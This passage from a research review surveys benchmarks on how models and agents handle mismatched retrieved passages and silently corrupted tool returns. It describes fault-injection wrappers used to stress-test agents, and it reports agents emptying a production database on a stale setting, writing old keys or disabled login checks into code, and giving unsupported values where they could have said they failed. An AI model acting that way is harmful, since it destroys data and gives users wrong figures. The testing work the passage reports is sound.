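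This definition does not depend on knowing the true answer, so software can apply it while a system is running. To test how well a model could apply it, people labelled 115 difficult question-context pairs by hand. Gemini 1.5 Pro, given one worked example in its instructions, labelled 93% of them correctly. Searching the text for the known answer was 81% accurate, and that method works only when the answer is known.

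The team then used Gemini to label three sets of questions: 452 about current facts, and two samples of 500 that often require the model to combine several facts. In one of these samples, Musique, 55.4% of the contexts were insufficient, even though the passages came with the dataset. Various models answered all the questions, and another model classified each answer as correct, wrong or an abstention.

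When the context was insufficient, the leading models still answered correctly 35–62% of the time. They had often learned the answer in training. Some questions had only two possible answers, and sometimes a model could combine a fact from the passages with one learned in training. Otherwise, the models tended to give a wrong answer more often than they abstained. A model with this tendency that was right on 35% of these questions gave an answer to at least two thirds of them.

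Adding documents also made models abstain less often. Gemini 1.5 Pro abstained on every question without documents and on 18.6% with them. The rate for Claude 3.5 Sonnet fell from 84.1% to 52%, and for GPT 4o only from 34.4% to 31.2%. Some of this drop is what RAG is meant to achieve, since many of the documents contained the answer. But Joren and colleagues suspect that having any text at all makes a model more confident, and the high rate of wrong answers from insufficient contexts is consistent with that explanation.

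The team combined the sufficiency label with the model's own estimate of how likely it was to be right, and withheld answers that seemed likely to be wrong. This raised the share of correct answers among those the system gave by 2–10%. Refusing whenever the label was "insufficient" would have thrown away the correct answers that models gave in those cases.

A sufficient context may still not belong to the task. The definition deliberately allows a context to be sufficient when its answer is wrong, or when it describes a different person with the same name as the one the expected answer concerns. If the lawyer asks only about "the Alder Court lease", the other company's lease contains a plausible answer and would pass a test for sufficiency.

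### True statements about the wrong year or person

Early experiments with bad passages mostly used irrelevant or false ones. In *Entity-based knowledge conflicts in question answering*, Longpre, Perisetla and colleagues (2021) changed names in passages to contradict what models had learned in training. In *Large language models can be easily distracted by irrelevant context*, Shi, Chen and colleagues (2023) added irrelevant sentences to maths problems, which distracted the models. *ClashEval* (Wu, Wu and Zou, 2024) found that false passages could lead models to give wrong answers to questions they could answer correctly unaided. Few of these passages resembled a mix-up, in which everything in the document is true but it concerns something else.

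Wang, Chu and colleagues (2026), in *MisleadQA*, built a test for that case. It has 959 multiple-choice questions, each about a particular entity, date or place. One might ask for California's minimum wage on January 1, 2015. The dataset contains three short passages for each question, and each passage pairs a scope (what the statement is about) with a value:

- The right passage, G = ⟨s, y*⟩, gives the correct value y* for the scope s in the question.
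- The out-of-scope passage, S = ⟨s′, ℓ⟩, truthfully gives the value ℓ for a different scope s′, such as the minimum wage in 2016.
- The false passage, F = ⟨s, ℓ⟩, gives that same value ℓ but claims that it applies to 2015.

The true passage about 2016 and the false passage about 2015 therefore point to the same wrong answer, which the team calls the lure. The other options are the correct answer, two more wrong values and "Insufficient information". The questions come from minimum-wage records, from a set of questions whose answers depend on time or place, and from Wikipedia articles about different people or things with the same name. Two annotators reviewed each question in a sample of 150, and both approved the question in 149 cases.

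Six openly available models answered every question without a passage, with each passage alone, and with the right passage before or after a misleading one. The main measure, the lure rate, counts only questions that the model had answered correctly with no passage:

lure rate = (questions on which the model switches to the lure) / (questions it had right with no passage)

| What the model received | Average lure rate |
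|---|---|
| Only the true passage about another scope | 29.3% |
| Only the false passage | 75.4% |
| The right passage and the true passage about another scope | 0.9% |
| The right passage and the false passage | 21.0% |

One model, OLMo-2-13B, raised the average to 29.3%. Given only the true passage about another scope, it chose the lure 72.8% of the time, while the other five models averaged 20.6%. Some of the "known" answers were lucky guesses. When the team checked 200 questions and kept only those that a model got right with the options in three different orders, the lure rate for out-of-scope passages fell from 27.7% to 18.4%.

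The kind of mismatch also mattered. Passages about another place misled models on 7.6% of the questions in one group, while passages about a namesake misled them on 73.6%. The namesake questions most resemble the case of the two Alder Court companies, but they all came from the same dataset, so its wording or subject matter may explain part of the difference.

The order of the passages made little difference when the wrong passage was out of scope, but a large difference when it was false. False passages misled models on 3.9% of questions when the right passage came first and on 38.1% when the false one did. RAG systems often put the passage with the highest similarity score first, so a false passage could do more harm when it is the one that most closely resembles the question. Both passages came after the question in this experiment, so the first passage may have had more influence because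 it was first or because it was nearer to the question.

### Two explanations for using the wrong document

When a model answers a question about 2015 from a passage about 2016, one explanation is that it fails to attach facts to the right year or entity and so does not notice the mismatch. The other is that its training has taught it to treat supplied text as the source of the answer. Many training examples pair a question with a passage that contains the answer, so a model could learn to look for an answer in whatever passage it is given.

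These explanations lead to different predictions. If the model's only problem is keeping track of what each fact refers to, it should not answer from a passage when it can tell that the passage concerns another year. Adding the right passage should not help much, because the model would then have two values to keep apart. If the problem is a habit of using supplied text, the model should sometimes answer from a passage that it can recognise as unsuitable. Adding the right passage should then remove most of the errors, because the habit would lead to the correct answer.

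In a separate test, Wang and colleagues asked each model, for 200 questions, whether a passage applied to the question, regardless of whether the passage was true. Models recognised out-of-scope passages as not applicable only 62.4% of the time, although every passage stated its scope explicitly. They chose the lure on 66.1% of the questions they otherwise knew when they had wrongly judged the passage applicable, and still chose it on 20.3% when they had correctly judged the passage not applicable.

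Models thus made errors about three times as often when they failed to see the mismatch, which supports the first explanation. That explanation is incomplete, because a fifth of the answers were wrong even after a correct judgement. OLMo-2-13B raises that figure, with 62.3% against an average of about 12% for the other five models, but all six made the error at least sometimes. The judgement and the answer came from separate requests, so a model may not have noticed the mismatch while it was answering. It may compare the years only when asked to.

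Errors nearly disappeared when the right passage was present, which supports the second explanation. If the models could not attach values to years, they would have confused the two passages, but they chose the correct answer 98.8% of the time. The test was easy, though, because the passages were single statements with explicit dates. The team also counted only questions that the model could already answer, so only the right passage matched the answer in its memory.

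Five of the six models did take some account of a passage's stated scope, though not enough. A false passage about 2015 misled them more often than a true passage about 2016, by 45 to 62 points. The gap was close to zero for OLMo-2-13B, as it would be for a model that accepted any text it received.

Wang and colleagues also changed the instructions, telling the models to answer only from passages that applied, not to correct them from outside knowledge, and to abstain if applicable passages were missing or in conflict. When the models had only an out-of-scope passage, the lure rate fell from 29.3% to 15.1%, and abstentions rose from 12.2% to 77.9%. The models could therefore act on the mismatches behind about half of the errors when told to. However, the instruction also lowered accuracy from 98.7% to 91.3% when they had only the right passage.

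An instruction that assumes the evidence is sound can make errors more likely. *MIRAGE* (2026) gave models questions about images without the images. Telling the models to base their statements on the visual evidence made most of them more likely to describe images that did not exist.

Long financial documents offer better evidence for the first explanation. *NumTrace* (2026) traces the numbers in AI agents' answers back to the filings they came from. Only about 2% of the claims it scored had a wrong value. More often, an agent copied a real number and gave it the wrong label. Of these mislabelled claims, 64% gave the wrong concept (such as reporting net income as revenue), 13% the wrong period and 12% the wrong entity or scope. A habit of relying on supplied text does not explain these errors, because the agent misunderstood a number in a filing it was right to use. Seekr's results may have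 a similar cause, since its models also had to find one figure among many similar ones.

Both explanations therefore seem partly right, and their importance depends on the material. When a model is given one short passage that states its own date, many of the errors come from the model's readiness to use it. Keeping track of what each number refers to is difficult in itself when the material includes long tables and several versions. None of these studies shows that training caused the readiness, because none of them varied the training. A direct test would be to ask one model the same questions before and after it is trained to answer from passages.

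### Scoring answers instead of warnings

Nearly all these experiments score the answer, and few record whether the model pointed out that the document was wrong. In MisleadQA's main test, a model could respond only with the letter of an option. If it chose the correct wage for 2015 after reading a passage about 2016, it got full credit, but it could not say that the passage was about another year. It could choose "Insufficient information", but a model might do so either because it saw the wrong date or because it was unsure.

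The separate recognition test comes closest to measuring a context integrity check. Models flagged 62.4% of the out-of-scope passages as not applicable and accepted all of the right passages. But the models had been asked to check, so these results do not show how often a model would raise the problem while doing something else, as an agent usually would be.

A model can also give a correct answer while relying on the wrong source. The Decoder's *AI models often give the right answers* describes CiteVQA, a benchmark from Peking University and the Shanghai Artificial Intelligence Laboratory in which models must answer a question about a PDF and show where the answer is. A right answer with a wrong citation scores zero. This catches some errors that ordinary scoring would miss, but a model could still cite the exact clause of the other company's lease without indicating that it was the wrong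 lease.

MisleadQA's results may also understate the danger for an agent that works with private files. Its lure rates cover only questions that the model could answer from memory, and when models were given only an out-of-scope passage, they still gave the correct answer 56.8% of the time. The agent that amends the lease of Alder Court Dental Ltd has no such memory. If it has only the other company's lease, it can use the wrong notice period or stop and ask. On the other hand, the six models had between 8 and 32 billion parameters, which is small by current standards, and Wang and colleagues switched off step-by-step reasoning in those that offered it. Larger models that reason before they answer may compare the names and dates without being told to.

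## Experiments that put wrong values into tool returns

An agent that recognises a wrong document when asked about it may still miss a wrong value that appears partway through a task. Researchers test for this with fault injection, in which they place a wrapper program between the agent and its tools. The wrapper passes each call to the real tool and returns the result unchanged, except at one chosen call, where it alters the result before returning it. The agent then continues the task with the altered result.

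Suppose the agent looks up the rent of Alder Court Dental Ltd in the firm's database. The database returns £48,000, and the wrapper silently changes it to £67,000. The researchers know the true rent and the step at which it changed, so they can compare this run with a run where the wrapper changed nothing.

Engineers have long tested ordinary computer systems this way. Kraishan points out that such tests measure only whether the system recovers, because ordinary software has no awareness to measure. An agent writes about what it is doing, so an experiment can also record whether the agent treated a result as a problem.

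### A calculator that gave wrong answers

*Tools Fail* (Sun, Min and colleagues, 2024) reports an early experiment on silent faults. The researchers gave five models 300 arithmetic problems, such as 9 × (20 + 7), along with a broken calculator's output. They changed a digit of the right answer, added or removed digits, or flipped the sign, so 25 might become 21, 205 or −25. The models tended to copy the wrong answer, often with an invented justification. Accuracy was up to 47% lower than without a calculator.

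Warning the models that "The tool can sometimes give incorrect answers" and asking them to verify the output improved accuracy. Among models told to reason step by step, GPT-3.5's accuracy rose from 46% to 81%, that of Cohere's Command-R+ from 60% to 84%, and GPT-4's from 86% to 89%.

The team then gave the models the easier task of only accepting or rejecting the calculator's output. Half of the 600 outputs were correct. GPT-4 judged more than 90% of them correctly even without a warning, while the smaller Command-R managed about 60%. When warned, the smaller models caught more of the wrong outputs but also rejected many correct ones.

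The larger models also caught most of the wrong answers to problems they could not solve themselves. A person can do the same, for instance by seeing that 120 × 131 must end in zero. An agent can therefore sometimes tell that a value is wrong without knowing the right one, though there are few such clues for a value like the rent in a private lease.

Sun and colleagues also tested errors that arose naturally in the components of a simulated household robot, such as an object detector labeling a tomato as an apple. GPT-4o and Gemini 1.5 Pro saw the image and judged whether the output was correct. Their best F1 scores, which combine the share of errors caught with the share of flags that were right, were between 60 and 69 out of 100. All of these models are now old, so the results are mainly of historical interest.

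### Error messages and plausible values

Kraishan moved the test into longer jobs. The study, from October 2026, covers 1,920 trials with six models on 24 tasks. In each task, the agent handles several requests in turn (typically five) in simulated settings such as a file system, a trading account or a travel booking service. Each task ran without a fault and with each of four faults:

- **Timeout:** the tool returns an error because it took too long.
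- **Missing tool:** the tool returns an error because it is no longer available.
- **Renamed input:** the tool rejects the call because one of its inputs now has a different name.
- **Silent corruption:** the call succeeds, but the wrapper moves a number by 20–60%, drops an item from a list or replaces a field.

Each fault occurred only once. Corruption changed what the agent read but not the underlying records, so an agent that repeated the lookup could get the right value. Kraishan excluded 226 trials in which the fault never occurred, usually because the agent did not call the affected tool.

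The judge model that decided whether an agent had noticed did not know which trials contained a fault. It also read fault-free trials, which gives a false-alarm rate:

| What the tool returned | Trials | Agent treated it as a problem |
|---|---|---|
| A correct result | 306 | 26.8% |
| A plausible wrong value | 374 | 58.8% |
| A timeout error | 379 | 91.6% |
| A missing-tool error | 273 | 91.2% |
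| A renamed-input error | 284 | 91.2% |

The three faults with error messages call for different responses. An agent can retry after a timeout, but it has to find another route when a tool is missing and rewrite its call when an input has been renamed. Agents still noticed all three at nearly the same rate, which suggests that they noticed because of the message. Timing does not explain why they noticed timeouts and corruption at different rates, since both typically occurred at the second step.

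Agents questioned wrong values more than twice as often as correct ones, so the content of what a tool returned had some effect, although the 58.8% also includes remarks that agents would have made about a correct result. Kraishan's conclusion that agents respond to the error channel and not to content is therefore a little too strong.

Agents missed 41% of the wrong values, but not all of these misses show carelessness. An agent can tell from its context that a list has lost an item it saw two steps earlier, but it may have nothing to compare an unfamiliar share price with. The results do not separate these cases.

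The measure of noticing also has weaknesses. Kraishan coded 100 trials by hand without seeing the judge's labels, and his codes matched the judge's on 85.9% of the 92 trials that both had coded. This gives a kappa of .69, where 0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is perfect agreement. Errors of that size are unlikely to produce a gap of 33 points, but they make differences of a few points harder to trust. The judge also depends on what the agent writes, so an agent that sees a wrong rent, looks it up again without comment and carries on would count as not having noticed.

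### Two clean runs that disagree

Kraishan scored recovery by comparing the simulated environment's final state with that of the same model's fault-free run:

A(Sₐ, Sᵣ) = |{f ∈ Sᵣ : Sₐ[f] = Sᵣ[f]}| / |Sᵣ|,

where Sₐ is the final state of the run, Sᵣ is the final state of the fault-free run, and f is a field such as an account balance. A is thus the share of fields that match, and a run counts as recovered only if A = 1. Using the model's own fault-free run means that a model too weak to do the task at all is not penalised for failing after a fault.

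Models do not do the same thing every time, however. Two fault-free runs of the same model on the same task ended in the same state only 63.3% of the time. The figure was 84.4% for Claude Haiku 4.5 without extended reasoning and 41.7% for three of the other models. Recovery rates make sense only against this baseline:

| Condition | Same final state as a fault-free run |
|---|---|
| No fault | 63.3% |
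| Silent corruption | 60.4% |
| Timeout | 59.6% |
| Renamed input | 59.2% |
| Missing tool | 39.9% |

Only a missing tool clearly lowered recovery. Most of the differences seen with the other faults also occur between fault-free runs, so a comparison that assumed fault-free runs always agree would have wrongly attributed those differences to the faults.

The low figure for silent corruption covers only what agents did to the environment. Suppose an agent reads a corrupted rent of £67,000 and reports it to the lawyer. No record changes, so the run counts as recovered even though the lawyer has the wrong figure. Agents that write memos or answer questions could therefore do much worse than this measure suggests. A cap of 15 tool calls per run, which 27% of runs reached, also limited recovery.

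### Scoring only the finished task

Larger benchmarks mostly record whether the agent completed its task, not whether it noticed anything wrong. One of them, ToolMaze, contains 400 tasks built from 270 simulated tools. In *When Tools Fail*, Zhu, Ma and colleagues (2026) ran nine models on these tasks with faults that were either announced or silent, and either temporary or permanent. The agent could get past a temporary fault by retrying. If the fault was permanent, it had to find another combination of tools or, if none existed, stop and report the problem.

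The silent faults in ToolMaze were supposed to be obvious. A language model generated them under instructions that common sense or basic logic must be enough to detect each one. A price might be negative, or a booking might be confirmed without a booking number. Some were mix-ups, such as the weather in Tokyo when the agent had asked about Beijing. Success rates still collapsed:

| Model | No fault | Temporary fault with an error message | Temporary silent fault |
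|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 77.0% | 49.0% | 5.8% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 71.3% | 59.8% | 6.8% |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 69.8% | 68.0% | 12.0% |

A single retry would have fixed the temporary silent faults, so the agents most likely saw no reason to retry. This makes ToolMaze stronger evidence of overlooked errors than Kraishan's study, where some wrong values may have been impossible to detect. But ToolMaze's instructions may have contributed to the failures, because an agent could take them as a reason to accept a strange result. They said that every fact must come from a tool call and that agents must never replace a tool result with their own knowledge.

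Zhu and colleagues also argue that larger models are only slightly more resilient. Across six openly available models, a tenfold increase in size was associated with a gain of 17.9 points in ordinary task success but only 4.9 points in recovery from faults. Six models from different developers are weak evidence for such a trend, because they differ in much more than size.

*PlanBench-XL* (Liu, Lin and colleagues, 2026) tested ten models on 327 retail tasks. The agent has to search a library of 1,665 tools for the ones it needs, and a typical task takes about 25 turns. The harder versions replace some useful tools with substitutes that return an error, return a wrong value without warning, or do a related but different job. At least one way to solve the task always remains.

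GPT-5.4 solved 51.9% of the tasks without substitutes, about 30% when only one route remained, and 11.4% when that route was the longest one. Faulty inputs don't explain all of this drop, because a longer route is harder to find even when every tool works. Comparing kinds of substitute is more informative, because Liu and colleagues kept the same tools blocked and changed only how the substitutes behaved. All four models in this test did worst when the substitutes silently returned wrong values.

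The benchmark also records whether agents reused those values. After a silent fault, agents passed the wrong value to a later tool call in 42.2% of cases. The rate was 55.9% for GPT-5.4 and 75.5% for Llama 3.3 70B. Agents never did this after an error message, but an error message contains no value to reuse. Tracking reuse doesn't require interpreting what an agent writes, but it misses cases where an agent failed to notice a wrong value and had no use for it. Some of the values were absurd, such as a refund status of "tuna", so at least some of the reuse involved errors that a person would easily spot.

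A success rate also doesn't show how an agent fails. When GPT-5.4 failed in the version without substitutes, it said it could not find the answer in 77.3% of cases. Llama 3.3 70B gave an unsupported value in 81.7% of its failures. The benchmark scores both as wrong, but a lawyer would much rather be told that the agent could not establish the rent than be given the wrong rent.

*AgentNoiseBench* (Wang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) covers the widest range of models, testing 24 on existing benchmarks with added disturbances. Some disturbances changed the user's messages. Others made tool calls fail or made their returns incomplete, incorrect, misleading, or cluttered with irrelevant text. A language model wrote the disturbances, and the team tuned its instructions to reduce the performance of one strong model, o3, as much as possible while leaving the tasks solvable. Accuracy fell by 20.8% on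 average. Because of the tuning, this is a stress test and does not estimate how much ordinary faults would reduce accuracy.

Tools that failed to return a valid response were the most harmful in this benchmark, whereas silent faults were the most harmful in ToolMaze and PlanBench-XL. The results can both be right, because an agent that recognises a failed call still lacks the information it asked for, so its success rate can fall even when it notices the problem. Success rates alone cannot show how much of the fall comes from missing faults and how much from the difficulty of working around them.

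### The same wrong value at the same point

Another difficulty is that agents reach a fault by different routes. One may have read three documents by then and another none, so they do not have the same chance of catching it. Zhang, Lin and colleagues (2026) removed this difference in *RITE*. They recorded runs of nine e-commerce workflows at a technology company and cut each recording at a value that mattered for the result. Every agent received the same recording up to that point and then continued freely for up to 25 steps.

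Each of the 167 cases, recorded from real workflows, came in three versions, with the correct value, a plausible wrong value, or an open failure. The team designed the test so that an agent could get the correct value by calling the original tool again. Of the 147 runs that did so after receiving a plausible wrong value, only 87 got the correct one.

Zhang and colleagues recorded noticing as well as success. Their definition is stricter than Kraishan's, because the agent had to point out the anomaly and also do something about it, such as calling the tool again. Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5 were the strongest of the ten models:

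| Measure | Claude Opus 4.8 | GPT-5.5 | Other eight models |
|---|---|---|---|
| Noticed a plausible wrong value | 33.6% | 28.0% | 20.8–26.3% |
| Noticed an open failure | 57.9% | 59.4% | 46.8–59.0% |
| Succeeded after a plausible wrong value | 40.3% | 36.3% | 27.7–34.0% |
| Succeeded with the correct value | 76.5% | 71.6% | up to 82.7% |

Claude Opus 4.8 noticed the most wrong values and kept the largest share of its normal success rate, though only 53%. Stronger models did somewhat better in this test, but none came close to solving the problem. The experiment does not show how models released later in 2026 would do.

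A language model judged that 146 of the 167 wrong values would have changed the recommendation or other result that the workflow produced. In one case, the altered record listed an article about shares under pets and cats. GLM-5.2, an openly available model, looked for more information about the user and found videos on comedy and daily life. It treated the lack of finance videos as support for an interest in pets and recommended cat litter and pet food, although the altered record was the only thing it had found about pets.

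Errors of this kind were among the hardest to notice. Agents noticed 12.1% of values that named a neighbouring category, 9.9% of those that named a category that was too broad or too narrow, and 34.2% of shifted numbers. They noticed 25.8% of cases where the wrapper swapped in a similar but different real entity, the error closest to confusing the two Alder Court companies. A wrong category looks odd only when compared with what else is known about the user. Some of these groups contain about 20 cases, so the exact order may change in a larger test.

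The timing of a fault may matter too. Agents in RITE noticed 26.4% of wrong values near the start of a workflow and 12.2% of those near the end, but only 13 of the 167 cases came near the end. In AgentNoiseBench, disturbances in the middle of a task harmed most models more than earlier or later ones did. Wang and colleagues suggest that agents make firmer decisions and absorb new material more readily at that stage, but the experiment did not test this explanation.

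Six university participants checked RITE's labels. The majority of a run's raters agreed with the automatic label for noticing in 87 of 100 runs (kappa = .74). Agreement on success was lower (kappa = .32), mostly because the judge model rejected answers that people accepted, so the true success rates may be higher than reported. The comparison between versions is more reliable because the same judge scored them all.

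The RITE paper also does not report how often agents wrongly flagged the correct value, so it gives hit rates but no false-alarm rate. In addition, the agents inherited a history they had not produced. They may have trusted it more or less than calls they had chosen to make, and the experiment cannot show which.

The differences in what these studies recorded explain why their headline figures do not line up:

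| Study | Number of models | Newest or strongest models | Evidence of noticing | What counts as success |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kraishan | 6 | Claude Haiku 4.5 | The agent writes about the result as a problem | The same final state as a fault-free run |
| ToolMaze, by Zhu and colleagues | 9 | GPT-5.5, Gemini 3.1 Pro | None | A completed task, or a justified stop |
| PlanBench-XL, by Liu and colleagues | 10 | GPT-5.4, Gemini 3.1 Pro | Only whether the agent reuses the wrong value | A correct final answer |
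| AgentNoiseBench, by Wang and colleagues | 24 | GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4.5 | None | A correct outcome reached through valid steps |
| RITE, by Zhang and colleagues | 10 | Claude Opus 4.8, GPT-5.5 | The agent points out the anomaly and acts on it | A final answer that resolves the request |

### Reasoning before acting

Some models write out their reasoning before they answer or call a tool. This might help them catch wrong values, since it gives them a chance to compare a result with what they already know. Kraishan tested this by giving the same tasks and faults to three pairs of models, each with a reasoning model and an ordinary one from the same family.

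The reasoning models noticed faults 9.3 points less often and changed their next action 10.4 points more often. Their recovery rate was 2.4 points lower, a difference that could easily be due to chance. Kraishan suggests that reasoning helps a model think of another course of action more than it helps the model check a returned value against the task.

These averages cover all four faults, so they do not isolate plausible wrong values. They also depend heavily on the Qwen family, where the gap in noticing was 16.6 points, compared with 6.2 for Claude and 4.0 for DeepSeek. The DeepSeek difference could easily be chance, and one of the DeepSeek models sometimes wrote its tool calls as ordinary text, so they never ran. The measure may also put reasoning models at a disadvantage. If the judge read only an agent's visible reply, it missed any doubts the agent raised and settled in its reasoning.

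Wang and colleagues also report that reasoning does not reliably protect models. In AgentNoiseBench, reasoning models often treated a disturbance as a meaningful signal and built an elaborate argument around it. The team says that reasoning models kept a smaller share of their scores than other models did in most settings.

The paper's scores slightly favor reasoning, however, when the comparison is limited to faulty tool returns and to the eight pairs in which a model was tested both with and without reasoning. On τ²-bench, a benchmark of interactive tasks, the reasoning version lost a smaller share of its score in six pairs. Claude Sonnet 4.5, for example, fell from 0.71 to 0.48 without reasoning and from 0.73 to 0.57 with it. The reasoning version also lost less in five pairs on another benchmark, VitaBench, and in five on search questions. Many of the differences are small. Together,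 the two studies give no good reason to rely on reasoning as a safeguard, but the evidence that it makes agents worse is weak.

### Why a warning helped in one experiment and not in another

A one-sentence warning made a large difference to the models with the broken calculator. Kraishan tried a similar instruction with Claude Haiku 4.5, with and without reasoning, in 480 extra trials. It asked the agent to check briefly after every tool call whether the result was what it expected. The rate at which the agent noticed errors rose by 0.6 percentage points without reasoning and 2.5 points with it, and neither change was distinguishable from chance. For plausible wrong values, the rate fell from 60.6% to 59.6%.

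Kraishan's explanation is that the tasks differ. Sun and colleagues asked a model to verify a single output, while the agents in the later study had to notice an anomaly while carrying out a plan and keeping track of several requests. A general instruction to check may be less effective when an agent has many other things to do. This is consistent with MisleadQA, where models sometimes answered from a passage that they had separately judged not to apply.

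The explanation is incomplete, because warnings have also worked in the middle of a task. Zhu and colleagues reran ToolMaze with instructions that mentioned possible tool failures. Success rates on temporary silent faults rose from 6.8% to 43.3% for Gemini 3.1 Pro and from 5.8% to 27.8% for Claude Sonnet 4.6. Zhang and colleagues tested a similar idea on about half of the RITE cases, telling three models to treat every tool result as possibly unreliable and adding a separate step for deciding whether to verify it. All three noticed more wrong values, but their success rates rose much less.

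Several differences from ToolMaze could account for Kraishan's result. Kraishan's instruction asked agents to check but did not warn them that a tool might return wrong data. ToolMaze's instructions included this warning and listed what to look for, such as missing fields and unreasonable values. They also told agents what to do when a step could not be completed, which alone may explain part of the gain.

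The faults also differed. ToolMaze's faults were meant to be obvious, so an agent that looked would usually find something. But a share price that is 30% too high can pass a careful check if the agent has nothing to compare it with, and different wording would not help.

The model may matter just as much. In ToolMaze, the same warning made little difference for some weaker models. On temporary silent faults, MiniMax M2.7 went from 9.5% to 9.3% and Qwen3.5-35B from 6.3% to 7.5%. Kraishan tested the instruction on only one small model, in two versions, so a stronger model might have responded to it.

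Researchers could find out which difference matters by giving the same agents the same faults and varying only the wording of the warning. They would also have to include correct tool results, to see how often a warning that makes an agent suspicious of a wrong rent also makes it question the right one. Neither result shows this, because Zhu and colleagues designed their warning for the runs with faults, and Zhang and colleagues reported the effect of theirs only for cases with a wrong value.

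## Experiments on what happens once an agent checks

An agent's doubt about a tool return helps only if the agent then looks again, gets better evidence, and bases its answer on that evidence. Suppose, as before, that the firm's database gives the rent as £67,000 instead of £48,000. The agent may suspect the figure but use it without checking. It may repeat the lookup and get £67,000 again. Or it may find £48,000 in the lease and still put £67,000 in its memo. The lawyer gets the same wrong figure in all three cases, but each case needs a different remedy.

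### From doubt to a second look

Agents that notice an error often do not get a new value from its source. In RITE, where agents take over a recorded e-commerce workflow, Zhang and colleagues tracked whether an agent went back to the tool that had produced a wrong value. Among runs in which the agent noticed the error, 65.5% succeeded if it repeated the call and 38.7% if it did not. Some of this gap may reflect easier cases, because the agents chose whether to repeat the call. In 57.8% of the runs with a noticed error, the latest value the agent had from the tool was still the wrong one, although the agent had acted on its doubt in some other way.

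Zhang, Wan and colleagues (2026), in *Don't Blindly Trust It*, gave misleading search results to a small model, Qwen2.5-7B, and it failed more often in runs where it hedged more in its first step. Harder questions may explain both the hedging and the failures, but the hedging did not stop the model from following bad evidence.

Agents also act on false claims without checking them against current evidence that they could consult. Sheng and colleagues call this an evidence-grounding defect when it leads the agent to do the wrong thing. For example, an agent reads that a payment server's address is out of date and uploads a report to a new one, although it could have found out that the original still works.

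Failure rates in this benchmark were high overall but varied widely. The team tested 14 model-harness pairings on 55 cases from 11 scenarios. The best pairing, Claude Sonnet 4.6 in Anthropic's coding agent Claude Code, still failed in 55.3% of runs. It never failed in a scenario about a database migration but always failed in two others, about billing records and login software. The harness sometimes made a large difference too. In the login scenario, Qwen3.6-Plus failed in 8% of runs in the Codex harness and in every run in the OpenClaw harness.

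Sheng and colleagues found that Claude avoided the error in the migration scenario by reading a downloaded helper script, seeing that running it would overwrite the decision Claude had to record, and checking the current records before writing anything. The team also inspected the code of four harnesses. All of them could block a risky command, but none made the agent confirm a claim before acting on it.

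### Facts that change after the agent reads them

A fact can become outdated without anyone making a false claim. Rapoport (2026), in *When your coding agent acts on a fact that has already changed*, tested this in Claude Code for Backslash Security, a company that sells security software for AI agents. In each run, the agent read a setting from a file, the setting changed without notice, and the agent then received a request that depended on it.

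In the most serious scenario, a line in a file determined which database a cleanup script would empty. When the agent read the file, the line named the development database. Rapoport then switched the project to another branch, a parallel version of its files, where the same line named the production database. The next request was to tidy up the test environment through four chores, one of which was running the script.

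| What changed | What the agent did wrong | Claude Sonnet 5 | Claude Opus 5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| The cleanup script's target became the production database | Ran the script on it | 10 of 12 runs | 5 of 12 |
| Login checks went from off to on | Wrote production settings with the checks off | 10 of 12 | 10 of 12 |
| The database moved to a new address | Wrote the old address into the code | 11 of 12 | 1 of 12 |
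| A new secret key replaced a leaked one | Wrote the old key into a script | 0 of 12 | 12 of 12 |

In the other seven cleanup runs, Opus reread the file just before acting, saw the production database and stopped. In the five runs where it went ahead, it restored the data from the project's version history, which would not hold a copy of a real production database. Sonnet avoided the stale key differently, in eight runs by writing a script that reads the key from its file each time it runs, and in four by proposing an approach and asking first.

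Claude Code refuses to overwrite a file that has changed since the agent read it. That safeguard did not help here because the agent read a value in one file and wrote it into another.

Backslash has a commercial interest in showing that agents need more protection, and the "databases" were short text files. The rates also varied between batches of the same test. But none of Rapoport's matching controls, in which nothing changed, produced a wrong value, so the unannounced change probably caused the errors.

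### A second attempt against an instruction to verify

Tao and Yin (2026), in *When Tools Silently Lie*, built a benchmark called ToxicBench that records separately whether an agent checks and which answer it then adopts. A proxy between the agent and its data tools changes what a tool returns but not the source table. In one example, the agent asks which store had the highest revenue. The tool correctly returns Store B with $450,000, and the proxy changes the store to Store A. The amount is still correct, so checking whether it looks reasonable will not expose the error. The agent has to check the source rows to see which store the amount belongs to.

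Other corruptions change totals, swap the meanings of columns, or supply an outdated description of the data. The main test used 118 tasks on small invented tables, most with fewer than a dozen rows. A GPT model attempted the tasks in three agent frameworks, with and without corruption. Corruption lowered the success rate from 99% to 67% in LangGraph, from 98% to 59% in smolagents and from 92% to 66% in AutoGen.

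The benchmark sorts the runs in which a corrupted return reached the agent by what the agent did next:

| Measure | What the agent did after the corrupted return | Final answer |
|---|---|---|
| Blind compliance | Neither pointed out a problem nor made a fresh check | The false one |
| Validated poison adoption | Made a fresh check | The false one |
| Recovery rate | Pointed out a problem or made a fresh check | The correct one |

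A fresh check is a new action that produces evidence relevant to the question, such as recalculating a total from the rows. Writing that a result "may need verification" does not count as one. The check can return corrupted data, so it shows only that the agent looked again. The recovery rate leaves out agents that reach the correct answer without checking or commenting. Blind compliance ranged from 27% of these runs in AutoGen to 53% in smolagents.

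Tao and Yin then tested whether telling an agent to verify its answer helps. They used Claude Haiku 4.5 in LangGraph on the same 118 tasks, and the proxy corrupted only the first suitable return in each run:

| Method | Success with corruption | Average time |
|---|---|---|
| One attempt | 89% | 17 seconds |
| Two separate attempts, keeping the second answer | 100% | 36 seconds |
| A second attempt with instructions to verify the first answer | 90% | 34 seconds |
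| The same, with a checklist for both attempts | 97% | 40 seconds |

An agent that simply started again did at least as well as one given the checklist, so the rise in success from 89% to 97% with the checklist doesn't show that the checklist helped. The proxy had usually made its one change during the first attempt, so the agent could read sound data on the second attempt whatever its instructions were. It also started the second attempt without seeing the first answer, which might otherwise have influenced it.

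The ten-point gap between the plain second attempt and the instruction to verify is less certain, because the software that scored the answers sometimes failed to recognise a correct one. On 20 tasks that two people also scored, they marked 100% of the answers produced under the instruction to verify as correct, while the software marked 80%. Overall, people and software agreed on 96% of 200 runs. The experiment therefore shows that verification instructions had no clear advantage over trying again, but not that they do harm.

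### When the second look returns the same error

A plain retry works only if the fault has gone away. In another test, Tao and Yin also used the proxy to corrupt later returns, giving each suitable return a 25%, 50%, 75% or 100% chance of corruption. In 101 of the 1,572 usable runs from the three methods with a second attempt, the agent made a fresh check and still gave the false answer.

In 78 of those 101 runs, every relevant check returned corrupted data. In the other 23, at least one check returned unaltered data, but the software could find the correct answer in that data in only one run. Most of these agents therefore had no good evidence to reject.

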